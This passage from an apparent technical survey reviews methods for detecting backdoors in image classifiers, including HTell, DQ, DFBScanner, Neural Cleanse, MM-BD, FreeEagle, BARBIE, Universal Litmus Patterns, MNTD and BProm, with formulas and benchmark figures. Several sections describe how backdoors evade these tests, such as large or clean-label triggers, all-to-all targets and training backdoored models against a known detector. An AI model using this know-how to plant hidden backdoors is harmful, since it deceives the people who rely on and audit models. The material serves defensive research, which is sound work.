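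The result was more puzzling for pre-trained encoders, where the attacker supplies only the backbone and an honest user trains a new head on it with clean data. HTell flagged 119 of the 120 resulting classifiers and none of 60 clean ones, even though nobody had tampered with the heads. A head trained on a corrupted backbone apparently inherits a distorted region for the target class. Alternatively, corrupted backbones may just produce unusual features, and the test may be detecting that difference from the clean models.

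### When the probes do not fit the head

Choosing the wrong kind of probe weakens the test considerably. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds on four designs:

| Design | Backdoored models caught, uniform probes | Backdoored models caught, normal probes | Clean models flagged, uniform probes | Clean models flagged, normal probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| VGG16 | 98.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
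| EfficientNet | 62.5% | 96.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| PreActResNet18 | 57.1% | 98.1% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

The probability formula above suggests a reason. Latent values in ResNet18 and VGG16 are never negative, and a backdoor in these networks tends to raise the average weight of the target class. Normally distributed probes centred on zero cancel this signal. Latent values in EfficientNet and PreActResNet18 can be positive or negative, so uniform probes reach only the region of latent space where every value is positive. In that region, a clean head may well favour one class, and a backdoor may have no detectable effect.

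The noise images in the first step are usually enough to choose the probe. A client testing an unfamiliar network design could still choose the worse one, because the sign of the latent values does not always identify the better probe, as with SqueezeNet.

### Backdoors without a single peak

With an all-to-all backdoor, no single class has to receive the triggered images from all the others. Su and colleagues measured how this affects a concentration score on CIFAR-10. The probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores as more concentrated than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance) was 1.0 for an all-to-one patch backdoor and 0.42 for one with ten targets.

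Clean-label backdoors may also lack a peak. Their poisoned images already belong to the target class, so training does less to expand the target region.

For both kinds of backdoor, Yu and colleagues use a variant called HTell-SIM, which uses the whole profile of average confidences. The tester averages the profiles of several clean models, then computes the cosine similarity between that average and the suspect model's profile. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. In the three-class example above, the profiles before and after the change have a similarity of 0.85.

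The tester should flag the model when the similarity falls below the threshold. Yu and colleagues print the inequality reversed, which would flag the models most like the clean ones. This is almost certainly a mistake, because a closely related test by some of the same researchers flags low similarity.

HTell-SIM detected 693 of 700 models with all-to-all backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. For clean-label attacks, it detected 86 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones. A low similarity shows only that the head is unusual, so HTell-SIM cannot identify a target class and might also flag a clean network trained in an unusual way.

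### Reading the weights without probes

For a linear head, uniform probes mostly measure something the tester could read directly from the weights, because the mean logit of class *i* over such probes is half the sum of the weights in w_i, plus b_i. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a test, which later papers call DQ, based on the average weight of each class.

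Their argument starts from the training rule. After each example, training adds to w_i a multiple of the latent vector:

w_i ← w_i + η (y_i − p_i) h

Here η is the learning rate, p_i is the predicted probability of class *i*, and y_i is 1 if the example is labelled *i* and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled *i*, so w_i normally gains positive multiples of latent vectors only from its own class. In an all-to-one attack, poisoned images from every class carry the target label *t*, so w_t gains positive multiples of latent vectors from every class. If those vectors are ReLU outputs, they have no negative values, so the target class's average weight should rise above those of the other classes.

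To judge whether the highest average stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

In the example with the changed head, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and Q is 1, the highest possible value. With eight classes, the largest value is an outlier at 90% confidence if Q exceeds 0.468, according to standard tables. The computation takes a fraction of a millisecond.

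The test's accuracy on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI depended on the type of trigger. For coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoors and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. Triggers that apply an Instagram filter to the whole picture were harder to find. The paper's list of thresholds gives a miss rate of 16.3% for them at a false positive rate of 9%, although its text gives 2%. The test also missed a backdoor in an age classifier because the target class started with an unusually low average weight, and the attack raised it too little to make it an outlier.

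In later trials, the signature depended heavily on the network's architecture. Yu and colleagues found that DQ caught 57.78% of 1,350 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15.51% of 232 clean ones. In a test with eight patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it caught every GoogleNet model and 96.88% of ResNet18 models, but only 3.13% of VGG16 models and none of the PreActResNet18 ones. The failure on PreActResNet18 fits the theory, because that network's latent values can be negative and the argument about average weights therefore does not hold. Of 44 models backdoored with LOTUS, DQ caught 6 and HTell caught 43.

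Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tried to fix this by measuring more properties of the same layer. They found that backdoors affect different networks in different ways. In one ResNet18 model, the attack had raised the constant b_t and barely changed the weights, while in two PreActResNet18 models it had stretched the lower tail of the weight distribution. Their test, DFBScanner, computes up to 62 indicators for each class. These include the mean, variance and length of the weight vector, its angle to the other weight vectors, the constant, and measures of how far the class differs from the rest.

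For each combination of dataset and design, DFBScanner uses the most useful indicators, selected with 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. It averages them into one score per class and compares these scores with those of clean models by cosine similarity. If the similarity is too low, it flags the model and reports the class with the highest score.

DFBScanner caught 97.22% of 4,320 backdoored models and flagged 16 of 382 clean ones (4.19%), taking about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. The false positive rate of 0.95% in the paper's summary comes from a smaller trial with 210 clean models. In other trials, DFBScanner caught all 40 bit-flip models, all 64 DFBA models and all 120 all-to-all models. The length of the weight vector was enough to expose the bit-flip backdoors, but the average weight, which DQ uses, was not.

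HTell has an advantage over DFBScanner when the head consists of several layers. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner caught only 80% of VGG16 models and 66% of small six-layer models. Yu, Fang and colleagues think that the anomaly in these models spreads over several fully connected layers, while DFBScanner examines only the last. HTell sends its probes through the whole head, and it caught every VGG16 model on CIFAR-10 in the patch-trigger test.

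The two approaches also differ when the client does not trust the hardware. Warnecke and colleagues built an altered processor that a scan of the stored file would miss. Probes run on that processor would pass through the altered weights if those weights were in the head, though Yu and colleagues did not test this case.

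## Searching for the input each class responds to most

HTell's random probes expose a backdoor only if the target class takes up an unusually large share of the latent space. A tester who can compute gradients can instead build a separate probe for each class. The tester picks a score to improve and starts from an arbitrary input. They calculate how the score changes with each entry of the input, then move the input a small step in the direction that improves the score fastest. They repeat this until the score stops improving, and the final input is the probe. Training works the same way, except that it changes the weights instead of the input. The search gives one or more numbers for each class, and the tester checks whether one class's numbers are unusual.

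These tests are slow because each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the search must be repeated for every class. Of the four main tests, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern to stamp on real images, MM-BD searches for a complete image, and FreeEagle and BARBIE search for latent vectors.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern that works on every picture

Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019. For each class *t*, it searches for a pattern that moves clean pictures of every other class into *t* while covering as little of the picture as possible. With *m* for the mask and *p* for the pattern, as in the stamping formula, the search solves

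min over m, p of: average over x of ℓ( t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p) ) + λ · |m|

Here *f* is the network, *x* runs over the clean pictures, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives class *t* a high probability. |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. An attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, so this sum is the number of pixels the trigger covers. The search also allows values in between so that it can compute a gradient. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks, and the program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

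The statistic for each class is the final |m|. In a clean network, a pattern has to override the content of nearly every picture from the other classes, which usually takes many pixels. In a backdoored network, the attacker has already trained in a pattern that does this. If the trigger covers 16 pixels, a mask with a sum of 16 solves the problem for the target class, so the smallest possible mask can't be larger than that. Wang and colleagues expect

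δ_t ≤ |trigger| ≪ δ_i for every other class *i*

where δ is the smallest mask that works for a class. The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on nearly all pictures. The second is an assumption about attackers and data: it requires a small trigger and classes that are otherwise hard to confuse.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. Four came from poisoned training data, and the other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack that uses a trigger designed to excite chosen neurons. A rule based on the median deviation flagged all six and none of the matching clean models. It also flagged some classes that nobody had tampered with, including 23 of the 1,283 in one face-recognition model.

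The test needs clean pictures, which a client who outsourced the training normally has. Several kinds of backdoor defeat it:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs of 32×32 pixels, the target class no longer stood out once the white square grew beyond 14×14, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 faces.
- **Triggers for one source class.** Such a trigger need not work on pictures of other classes, so there may be no small pattern that moves them all. Searching every pair of source and target separately found one of these backdoors in a digit classifier, but it multiplies the cost by the number of classes.
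- **Many target classes.** With separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs, small masks were no longer unusual enough for the outlier rule.

A search took 14.6 seconds per class on the face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For more complicated models, Wang and colleagues estimated that the full analysis would take up to 17 days. They found that the ranking of classes settles after about ten rounds of the search, so they stopped the search early for all but the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This cut the total time from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

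### MM-BD: the largest lead a class can reach

A mask and a pattern describe a patch well, but not a trigger that shifts every pixel slightly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, therefore dropped the trigger from the search. They compute a maximum margin for each class *c*:

r_c = max over x of [ z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x) ]

The bracketed term is class *c*'s logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and *x* can be any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each class, the search starts from 30 random images and keeps the best result. It requires the network's weights but no clean images.

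The target class should have the largest margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned picture, while natural features vary. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. A network trained repeatedly on one pattern with the same label overfits to it, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

A linear network shows part of the reason. Suppose training gives every example a lead of at least τ for its label. For a clean picture *x* of class *s*, this means (w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ. If the attacker adds a trigger *v* to the same picture and labels it *t*, then (w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ. Adding the two inequalities gives

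(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone gives class *t* a lead over *s* at least twice as large as the lead required in training for an ordinary picture. This doesn't prove that the target has the largest maximum margin, because other classes may exceed their lower limit by far more. If the attack has only one source class, the inequality also doesn't constrain *t*'s lead over the remaining classes. The evidence for MM-BD therefore comes mainly from measurements.

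To decide whether one class stands out, the tester sets the largest margin aside, fits a gamma distribution to the others, and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where *K* is the number of classes and *H* is the fitted cumulative distribution. The tester flags the model if *p* is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest margin then has to lie beyond the 99.4th percentile of a curve fitted to nine numbers. That is very little data for such an extreme percentile, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues name it as a source of false alarms on CIFAR-10.

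In the main comparison, MM-BD detected 478 of 520 backdoored models and correctly identified their target classes, while wrongly flagging 7 of 100 clean models. It did especially well on triggers that Neural Cleanse cannot easily represent, such as a slight change to a single pixel. When that trigger worked on images from all other classes, MM-BD detected all 30 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and Neural Cleanse detected 11. On the same graphics card, MM-BD took 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model and 503 seconds for a model with 200 classes, while Neural Cleanse took 308 seconds and about three hours.

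MM-BD is weaker against clean-label attacks that succeed only some of the time. It caught 1 of 10 backdoored models when the attack success rate was 11%, 6 of 10 at 65%, and all 10 at 94%. An all-to-all backdoor defeats the outlier rule because every class is a target, leaving none for comparison. The margins were still larger than in clean networks, so a tester who has clean models could set a fixed threshold on the margin instead.

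Clean networks can also contain a class with an unusually large margin. MM-BD tolerated moderate class imbalance in the training data, but raised false alarms when one class had many more pictures than the others. The strong class features that can mislead HTell can also mislead this search, because it follows whatever raises the score most. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* proposes changing the objective so that the search moves at right angles to the natural features of the class under test. This change can be added to many existing detectors, but it requires a small set of clean pictures, so MM-BD would lose one of its main advantages.

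### FreeEagle: optimising latent vectors

Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *FREEEAGLE*, moved the search from images to latent vectors in 2023. They split the network much earlier than HTell does, at the 8th layer of VGG-16 for example, and search for the latent vector that each class responds to most:

h_c = argmin over h of [ ℓ( c, C(h) ) + λ‖h‖ ]

*C* stands for the later layers, and the second term keeps the vector short. If the split comes after a ReLU, the search also keeps every entry at zero or above. The tester runs the search twice per class and averages the two vectors.

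In the later layers of a backdoored network, trigger features must override the features of the source classes. Fu and colleagues argue that this slightly raises the target class's probability even without a trigger, perhaps to 0.01 where another class would get 0.00001. Real pictures vary too much in quality to show this difference reliably, but optimised vectors are more uniform.

The tester feeds each h_c through the later layers and records the probabilities of all the other classes. Averaging over the vectors gives a value v_k for each class *k*, and the score is

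M = (largest v − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of these values. A high score means that the vectors of other classes lean towards one particular class.

Similar classes complicate the use of this score. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, which scored 0.96, the vector for "dog" also raises the probability of "cat". One patch backdoor raised the score to 3.68, but another lowered it to 0.40. The second backdoor's target stood out only about as much as "cat" did, and having two high values made the largest one less unusual. Fu and colleagues therefore use the distance from a typical clean score, which they set at 1.0 for colour images. The three networks then score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60. The test needs no pictures, but it requires knowledge of how clean models score, and Fu and colleagues fitted its threshold to 30% of their clean and backdoored models.

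Across all datasets and triggers, FreeEagle caught 65% of backdoored models and flagged 4% of clean ones. Results varied widely by trigger. It caught 99% of traffic-sign models with a patch trigger that worked on every class, but only 62% of models triggered by a natural feature, in this case a meadow in the background.

Because each vector represents a possible source class, FreeEagle can also find backdoors that work on only one source class. It caught 70% to 89% of these, depending on the dataset and trigger, while Neural Cleanse never caught more than 33%. Neural Cleanse also did poorly when the trigger was a photo filter that worked on every class, catching 13% to 51% of these backdoors. A filter changes the whole picture, so a small mask can't reproduce it.

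FreeEagle is less reliable when a model has few classes, because quartiles calculated from only, say, ten values are imprecise. Its running time ranged from 18 seconds for a digit classifier to 18 minutes for a traffic-sign classifier. In the same trials, Neural Cleanse took 32 minutes for the digit classifier and ten hours for the traffic-sign classifier.

### BARBIE: letting latent vectors compete

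*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also optimises latent vectors near the middle of the network, but compares them in pairs. For each class *k*, it computes an ordinary vector u_k, which gives *k* a high probability, and an isolated vector q_k, which does the same and also lowers the probability of every other class. In a backdoored network, the isolated vector of the target class should contain more of the trigger's features.

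They then mix the vectors and record how much of one it takes to overturn the other. The relative competition score is

R(b→k) = the smallest β for which (1 − β) q_b + β u_k receives label *k*

For example, suppose the later layers are linear, q_b gives class *b* a logit of 4 and class *k* a logit of 0, and u_k does the reverse. The mixture changes label at β = 0.5. If a backdoor raises the logit of *b* on q_b to 8, the label doesn't change until β = 0.67.

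Zhang and colleagues first tried the score on latent vectors of real pictures. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the target class averaged 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for classes in a clean network. But with an attack that computes a different trigger for each picture, the target class averaged 0.17, so unusually low scores also count as suspicious.

BARBIE uses every score in the table of class pairs, the averages for each class in both directions, the differences between those averages, and seven statistics of the whole distribution. For ten classes, this makes 127 numbers. For each number, the tester finds the range among known clean models, widens it, and flags a model whose value falls outside it. BARBIE needs no pictures and no backdoored examples, but Zhang and colleagues used about 60 clean models for each dataset.

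On the four main datasets, BARBIE detected between 84% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the attack, and flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of clean ones. When the ranges were not widened, it flagged 16% to 22% of clean models.

In the same trials, BARBIE caught every CIFAR-10 model with triggers computed for each picture. FreeEagle caught 88% of these models when the triggers led to many target classes, but 33% when they all led to one. FreeEagle also missed all the patch backdoors in networks with 200 classes, which is surprising because Fu and colleagues report better results with more classes.

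BARBIE can miss a weak clean-label backdoor. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces such an attack, which poisons few pictures. On CIFAR-10, BARBIE's published code caught an average of 2% of 20 models with this backdoor and flagged 7.3% of 200 clean ones. The target class's score averaged about 0.51, well within the clean range.

### The 2026 retest

Yu and colleagues ran all four tests on the same 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to show the advantages of their own competing method, HTell. However, they used the original programs and adjusted the thresholds for each combination of dataset and network design.

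| Test | Backdoored models caught, own trial | Clean models flagged, own trial | Backdoored models caught, retest | Clean models flagged, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 of 6 | none | 53% to 61% on colour images, all on digits | 13% to 18% on colour images, none on digits |
| MM-BD | 91.9% | 7.0% | 35.1% | 19.4% |
| FreeEagle | 65% | 4% | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| BARBIE | 84% to 100% | 0.3% to 3.7% | 87.85% | 59.05% |

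Taken together, the results on the four datasets imply that Neural Cleanse detected about 56% of the backdoored models, which is higher than the total Yu and colleagues report.

BARBIE still flagged most backdoored models, but at only about one and a half times the rate at which it flagged clean ones, so a flag was weak evidence of a backdoor. Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean models, trained from scratch with different random seeds, varied more than BARBIE's ranges allowed.

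The number of clean models used to set those ranges may matter as much. Yu and colleagues had 150 clean models for adjusting the older tests, spread over 20 combinations of dataset and design, or seven or eight per combination if they divided them evenly. With eight models, a new clean model has a 22% chance of falling outside the unwidened range on any one number, compared with about 3% with 60 models. BARBIE checks at least 127 numbers, so false alarms should rise quickly, even though many of those numbers are closely related.

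Other results fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that BARBIE's false positive rate fell sharply as they gave it more clean models. In a separate trial on pre-trained encoders, Yu and colleagues trained another 40 clean classifiers to set up BARBIE, and it flagged only 6 of 60 clean models. A client with only a handful of clean models will probably get results closer to those of the retest than to those reported in the BARBIE paper.

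The results for MM-BD are harder to reconcile. In its original trial, it caught all 60 ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger that worked on every class. When Yu and colleagues tested it on the same dataset and design, using eight patches of different sizes, colours and positions, it caught 8 of 32 models. Detection varied greatly with the patch, as MM-BD found one of the eight in every model of four designs and another in only 4 of 20 models. In a further test, it wrongly flagged 19 of 20 clean networks of the larger ResNet50 design. Its detection rule needs no clean models for reference, but it seems to work well on some designs and fail on others, and a client without clean models cannot tell which.

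Papers that introduce a new test often report poor results for rival tests, and the results for Neural Cleanse vary widely between papers. Fu and colleagues report that it caught 90% of VGG16 models trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, with no false positives. Zhang and colleagues report 8% for the same dataset, model design and type of trigger, with a false positive rate of 5%. Details of the trigger, the training or the program's settings must account for the gap. The retest is the broadest comparison of the four methods, but its exact percentages deserve caution for the same reason.

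Running times are less open to dispute, because Yu and colleagues ran every test on the same kind of hardware.

| Test | Digits (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10) | Traffic signs (43) | TinyImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.8 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 1.2 hours | over 24 hours |
| MM-BD | 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 30 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 6 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 30 minutes |
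| BARBIE | 1.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1 hour | 5.3 hours |

The TinyImageNet networks are also larger, so the number of classes is not the only reason for the increase. Even a day may be acceptable for a client testing one delivered model, but it would hardly be practical for a repository that receives thousands.

### A pattern to inspect or a score

Neural Cleanse produces a picture of the suspected trigger, which the client can inspect by eye or stamp on held-back pictures to count how many change class. In the four models that Wang and colleagues trained on poisoned data, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the attacker's trigger and looked roughly similar. In the two models with triggers designed around chosen neurons, the pattern appeared elsewhere and looked different.

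| Model | Size of the attacker's trigger, in pixels | Size of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger designed around neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark designed around neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The recovered patterns were smaller than the original triggers because the search drops every pixel the backdoor doesn't need. They still activated the same internal neurons, though less strongly.

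A working pattern does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. The search adjusts λ until the pattern makes the network assign nearly all pictures to the target class, so it is designed to produce a working pattern for every class, even in a clean network. The client has to judge whether the pattern is suspiciously small and whether it resembles a natural feature of the class. But if a 15-pixel mark makes the network classify almost any traffic sign as a speed limit, the client has good reason to reject the model, whatever caused the weakness.

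Inspecting the recovered triggers can also help where the outlier rule fails. When Wang and colleagues planted backdoors for many traffic signs at once, no single class stood out, but the search still recovered triggers that looked similar to the originals.

The client can also use the recovered pattern to repair the network. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data, stamped the pattern on a fifth of it without changing the labels, and trained the network on this sample for one pass. For traffic signs, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, while accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 92.9%. If the network has several triggers for the same class, one round of search and repair may not be enough. With nine white squares in different positions, each search found only one, and it took three rounds to bring all nine success rates below 5%.

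The other three tests give the client much less to examine. MM-BD's search can change the whole image, so its result may not look like the trigger, and the latent vectors of FreeEagle and BARBIE are not images. MM-BD and FreeEagle identify a suspected target class, but BARBIE reports only whether the model looks backdoored. If a client rejects a model because MM-BD gave a *p* of 0.04, the contractor can reply that about one clean model in twenty should fail the same test.

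However, a score can reveal backdoors that no small patch can trigger, such as those that respond to photo filters. Defenders can also sometimes repair a network without knowing the trigger pattern. Wang, Xiang and colleagues limited how strongly each neuron could respond, using 20 clean pictures per class to choose the limits. For a patch that worked on every class, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.8%. For a faint chessboard pattern across the whole picture, the rate stayed at 99.5%, although MM-BD had detected most of those backdoors.

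A client with clean pictures could combine the two approaches by using MM-BD to identify a suspect class and then reconstructing a trigger for it. The client would also need masks for some other classes to know what size is normal. With 100 other classes, as in the shortened version of Neural Cleanse, the reconstruction would take about 25 minutes on the face-recognition model, compared with 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. This saves time only if MM-BD identifies the right class, and a mask of normal size would not show that the model is clean, because the trigger might not be a patch.

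## Learning the probes from collections of clean and backdoored models

Neural Cleanse and the other search methods rely on a rule that researchers worked out in advance, for example that an unusually small pattern leads to the target class. A tester can instead learn the rule from examples by training many clean and many backdoored models, then using an optimiser to find the images on which the two groups' outputs differ most. After that, testing a new model takes only a few queries.

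### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained between 1,000 and 2,000 image classifiers for each dataset and network design, half of them with a backdoor. Each backdoor used one of 20 small patches and sent pictures of one source class to one target class. They then optimised up to ten probe images z_1, …, z_M together with a small classifier *c*:

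min over z and c of: Σ_n ℓ( y_n, c( f_n(z_1), …, f_n(z_M) ) ) + λ Σ_m R(z_m)

Here f_n is the *n*th training model, and y_n is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The term R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the probes smooth. With ten probes and ten classes, *c* takes 100 logits as a single list and returns the probability of a backdoor.

Optimising the probes requires the weights of the training models, which the tester has. The test itself requires only the suspect model's scores for the finished probes, so a customer with query access can run it.

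Kolouri and colleagues evaluated the test on separate models, whose backdoors used ten patches not used in the training models. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset and design | Ten noise images | Variant of Neural Cleanse | One optimised probe | Ten optimised probes |
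|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, VGG type | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG type | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG type | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet type | 0.54 | not run | 0.86 | 0.92 |

For the noise column, they trained the classifier in the same way but left the images random. The result was close to chance except on digits. This does not directly contradict the noise tests of Erichson, Ren and others, because those tests look for a high score in any class, and a simple classifier of this kind can't easily express that rule when the target class differs from model to model. A backdoor with a single source class also requires less widening of the target class's region.

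Kolouri and colleagues think the optimised probes work because each becomes a collage of many possible triggers. Testing a traffic-sign network with the probes took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for their variant of Neural Cleanse, which tried every pair of source and target classes.

Probes fitted to one architecture also worked on networks of the same type with random depths and widths, but they lost some sensitivity when moved between VGG and ResNet. Changing the trigger size also affected detection. Probes trained on 7×7 patches detected 5×5 patches with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80, although both triggers are small squares on the same traffic signs.

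### Meta neural analysis

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, proposed a very similar test, MNTD. It too optimises ten probes together with a small classifier. The difference lies in the training models, which they call shadow models. Instead of choosing from a fixed set of patches, their program draws a new random attack for each backdoored model:

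x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ [ (1 − α) p + α x ]

This is the stamping formula with a transparency α added. If α is 0, the pattern replaces the pixels under the mask. If the mask covers the whole picture and α is 0.9, the pattern is a faint overlay. The program also randomly picks the target class and the share of poisoned examples, between 5% and 50%. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for each task.

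Detection can work even when the shadow models are much less accurate than the model under test. Xu and colleagues gave the tester only 2% of the original training data, and the clean shadow models for CIFAR-10 reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for overlays. The average AUC was over 0.97 across nine trials, which also covered speech commands, electricity readings and film reviews. For digits, preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each test then took 2.6 milliseconds.

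They also tried a version trained only on clean models, which flags anything unfamiliar. Its AUC was 0.62 for patches on digits and 0.64 for patches on CIFAR-10, so the backdoored examples clearly matter. But the attacks under test did not have to match those examples closely:

| What differed from the shadow models | AUC, digits | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger shape, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
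| All-to-all backdoor | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor added by retraining a finished model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor that stays dormant until the user adapts the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Tester's pictures from another dataset | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The all-to-all result matters because such backdoors defeat most tests that look for a single unusual class. The test was less accurate on a new network design. Xu and colleagues trained it on five designs for telling dogs from cats and applied it to a sixth. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, though they used only 64 shadow models per design.

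MNTD fails against an attacker who has its probes and classifier, because the attacker can add the classifier's score to the training loss and train the model until it passes. Xu and colleagues therefore made a version that draws the classifier's weights at random and optimises only the probes, so the tester can make a new, secret test from the same shadow models. When attackers trained against a classifier with their own randomly drawn weights, the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.97.

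### Backdoors trained to resemble clean models

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that gave MNTD a harder test. Three of MNTD's developers helped organise it. The organisers added backdoors by training clean networks further, with a penalty for differing from clean networks. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger. MNTD's AUC was 0.63, below Neural Cleanse's 0.74. In the final round, which used a contestant's method of hiding the backdoor, MNTD scored 0.50.

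The winning detectors scored almost 1.00 in both rounds. One winner trained a simple regression on simple statistics of each layer's weights, without using probes. Evidently, hiding a backdoor from one kind of test had left traces that another kind could detect. However, contestants in the main detection track had labelled examples of the same kinds of hidden backdoor, which a client would not normally have.

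Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, also learn from the weights. They pick the thousand weights that best separate clean from backdoored training models and fit a logistic regression. If the networks started from different random weights, the same internal unit can have a different position in each network, so comparing weights by position can do little better than guessing. Sorting each layer's weights by value first largely solves this. The method still needs many labelled models of the same design. For their trials on TrojAI data, Huster and colleagues chose rounds that mostly had at least 40 models per design.

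### Getting by with twenty models

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces BProm, a test designed to need fewer training models. The tester takes small pictures from an unrelated dataset, surrounds each with the same frame of adjustable pixels, and optimises the frame to make the suspect model sort the pictures into their classes. Huang and colleagues argue that this works less well on a backdoored model, because the backdoor's target class borders on all the others and distorts the mapping between the two sets of classes. A classifier trained on 20 shadow models then classifies the suspect model as clean or backdoored from its confidences on the framed pictures.

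BProm's backdoored shadow models all had a patch as the backdoor. BProm still averaged an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on traffic signs across eight attacks. It also worked when the shadow models were ResNets and the suspects were MobileNets, a smaller design. Preparation took 4.8 hours with 20 ResNet18 shadow models.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BProm struggles with all-to-all backdoors. Its results at lower poisoning rates are also uneven. When an overlay attack poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 images instead of 20%, BProm's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, although the attack still succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images. For a patch attack, they report an AUC of 1.00 even at 0.2% poisoning.

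### Buying a model to test the provider

All these collections contain backdoors with artificial triggers. A semantic backdoor is triggered by ordinary content, such as cars with racing stripes or cars in front of a striped wall, and there may be no pattern that an attacker could cut out and stamp on other pictures. Fu and colleagues used another semantic trigger, a meadow background, to test FreeEagle.

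*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a consumer protection authority. The authority poses as a customer, orders a model from a company that trains models for others, and chooses the data, network design and training recipe. It can't check the result by retraining the model and comparing the weights, because parallel hardware makes even two honest runs differ, and a dishonest provider can attribute differences caused by tampering to the hardware.

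The authority therefore trains a reference pool on hardware it trusts. In the main trials, the pool had 14 clean models, which differed only in their random seeds, and 14 with semantic backdoors. To make a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, Berta and colleagues picked a class and added unrelated pictures under its label, such as fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones and assigned the attacker's label to about 90% of the unrelated pictures.

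In many backdoored models, the altered class also attracted other unfamiliar pictures unrelated to the attack, much like the sink that noise tests look for. But clean models had such classes too, so the authority can't rely on concentration alone. It measures how far the delivered model is from the clean models in the pool.

### Measuring the distance between two models

To compare two models, the authority gives both the same picture *x* and computes the cosine distance between their logits, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

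d(x) = 1 − ( z¹(x) · z²(x) ) / ( ‖z¹(x)‖ ‖z²(x)‖ )

The authority repeats this for a set of images and uses the standard deviation of the results as the distance between the models. Berta and colleagues also tried the average, the median and the maximum, and found the standard deviation the most reliable.

Suppose two models differ by 0.02 on 90 pictures and by 0.50 on the 10 affected by the backdoor. The median difference is 0.02, which hides the backdoor. The average is 0.068, the same as for two models that differ by 0.068 on every picture. The standard deviation distinguishes the two pairs, since it is 0.144 for the first and 0 for the second.

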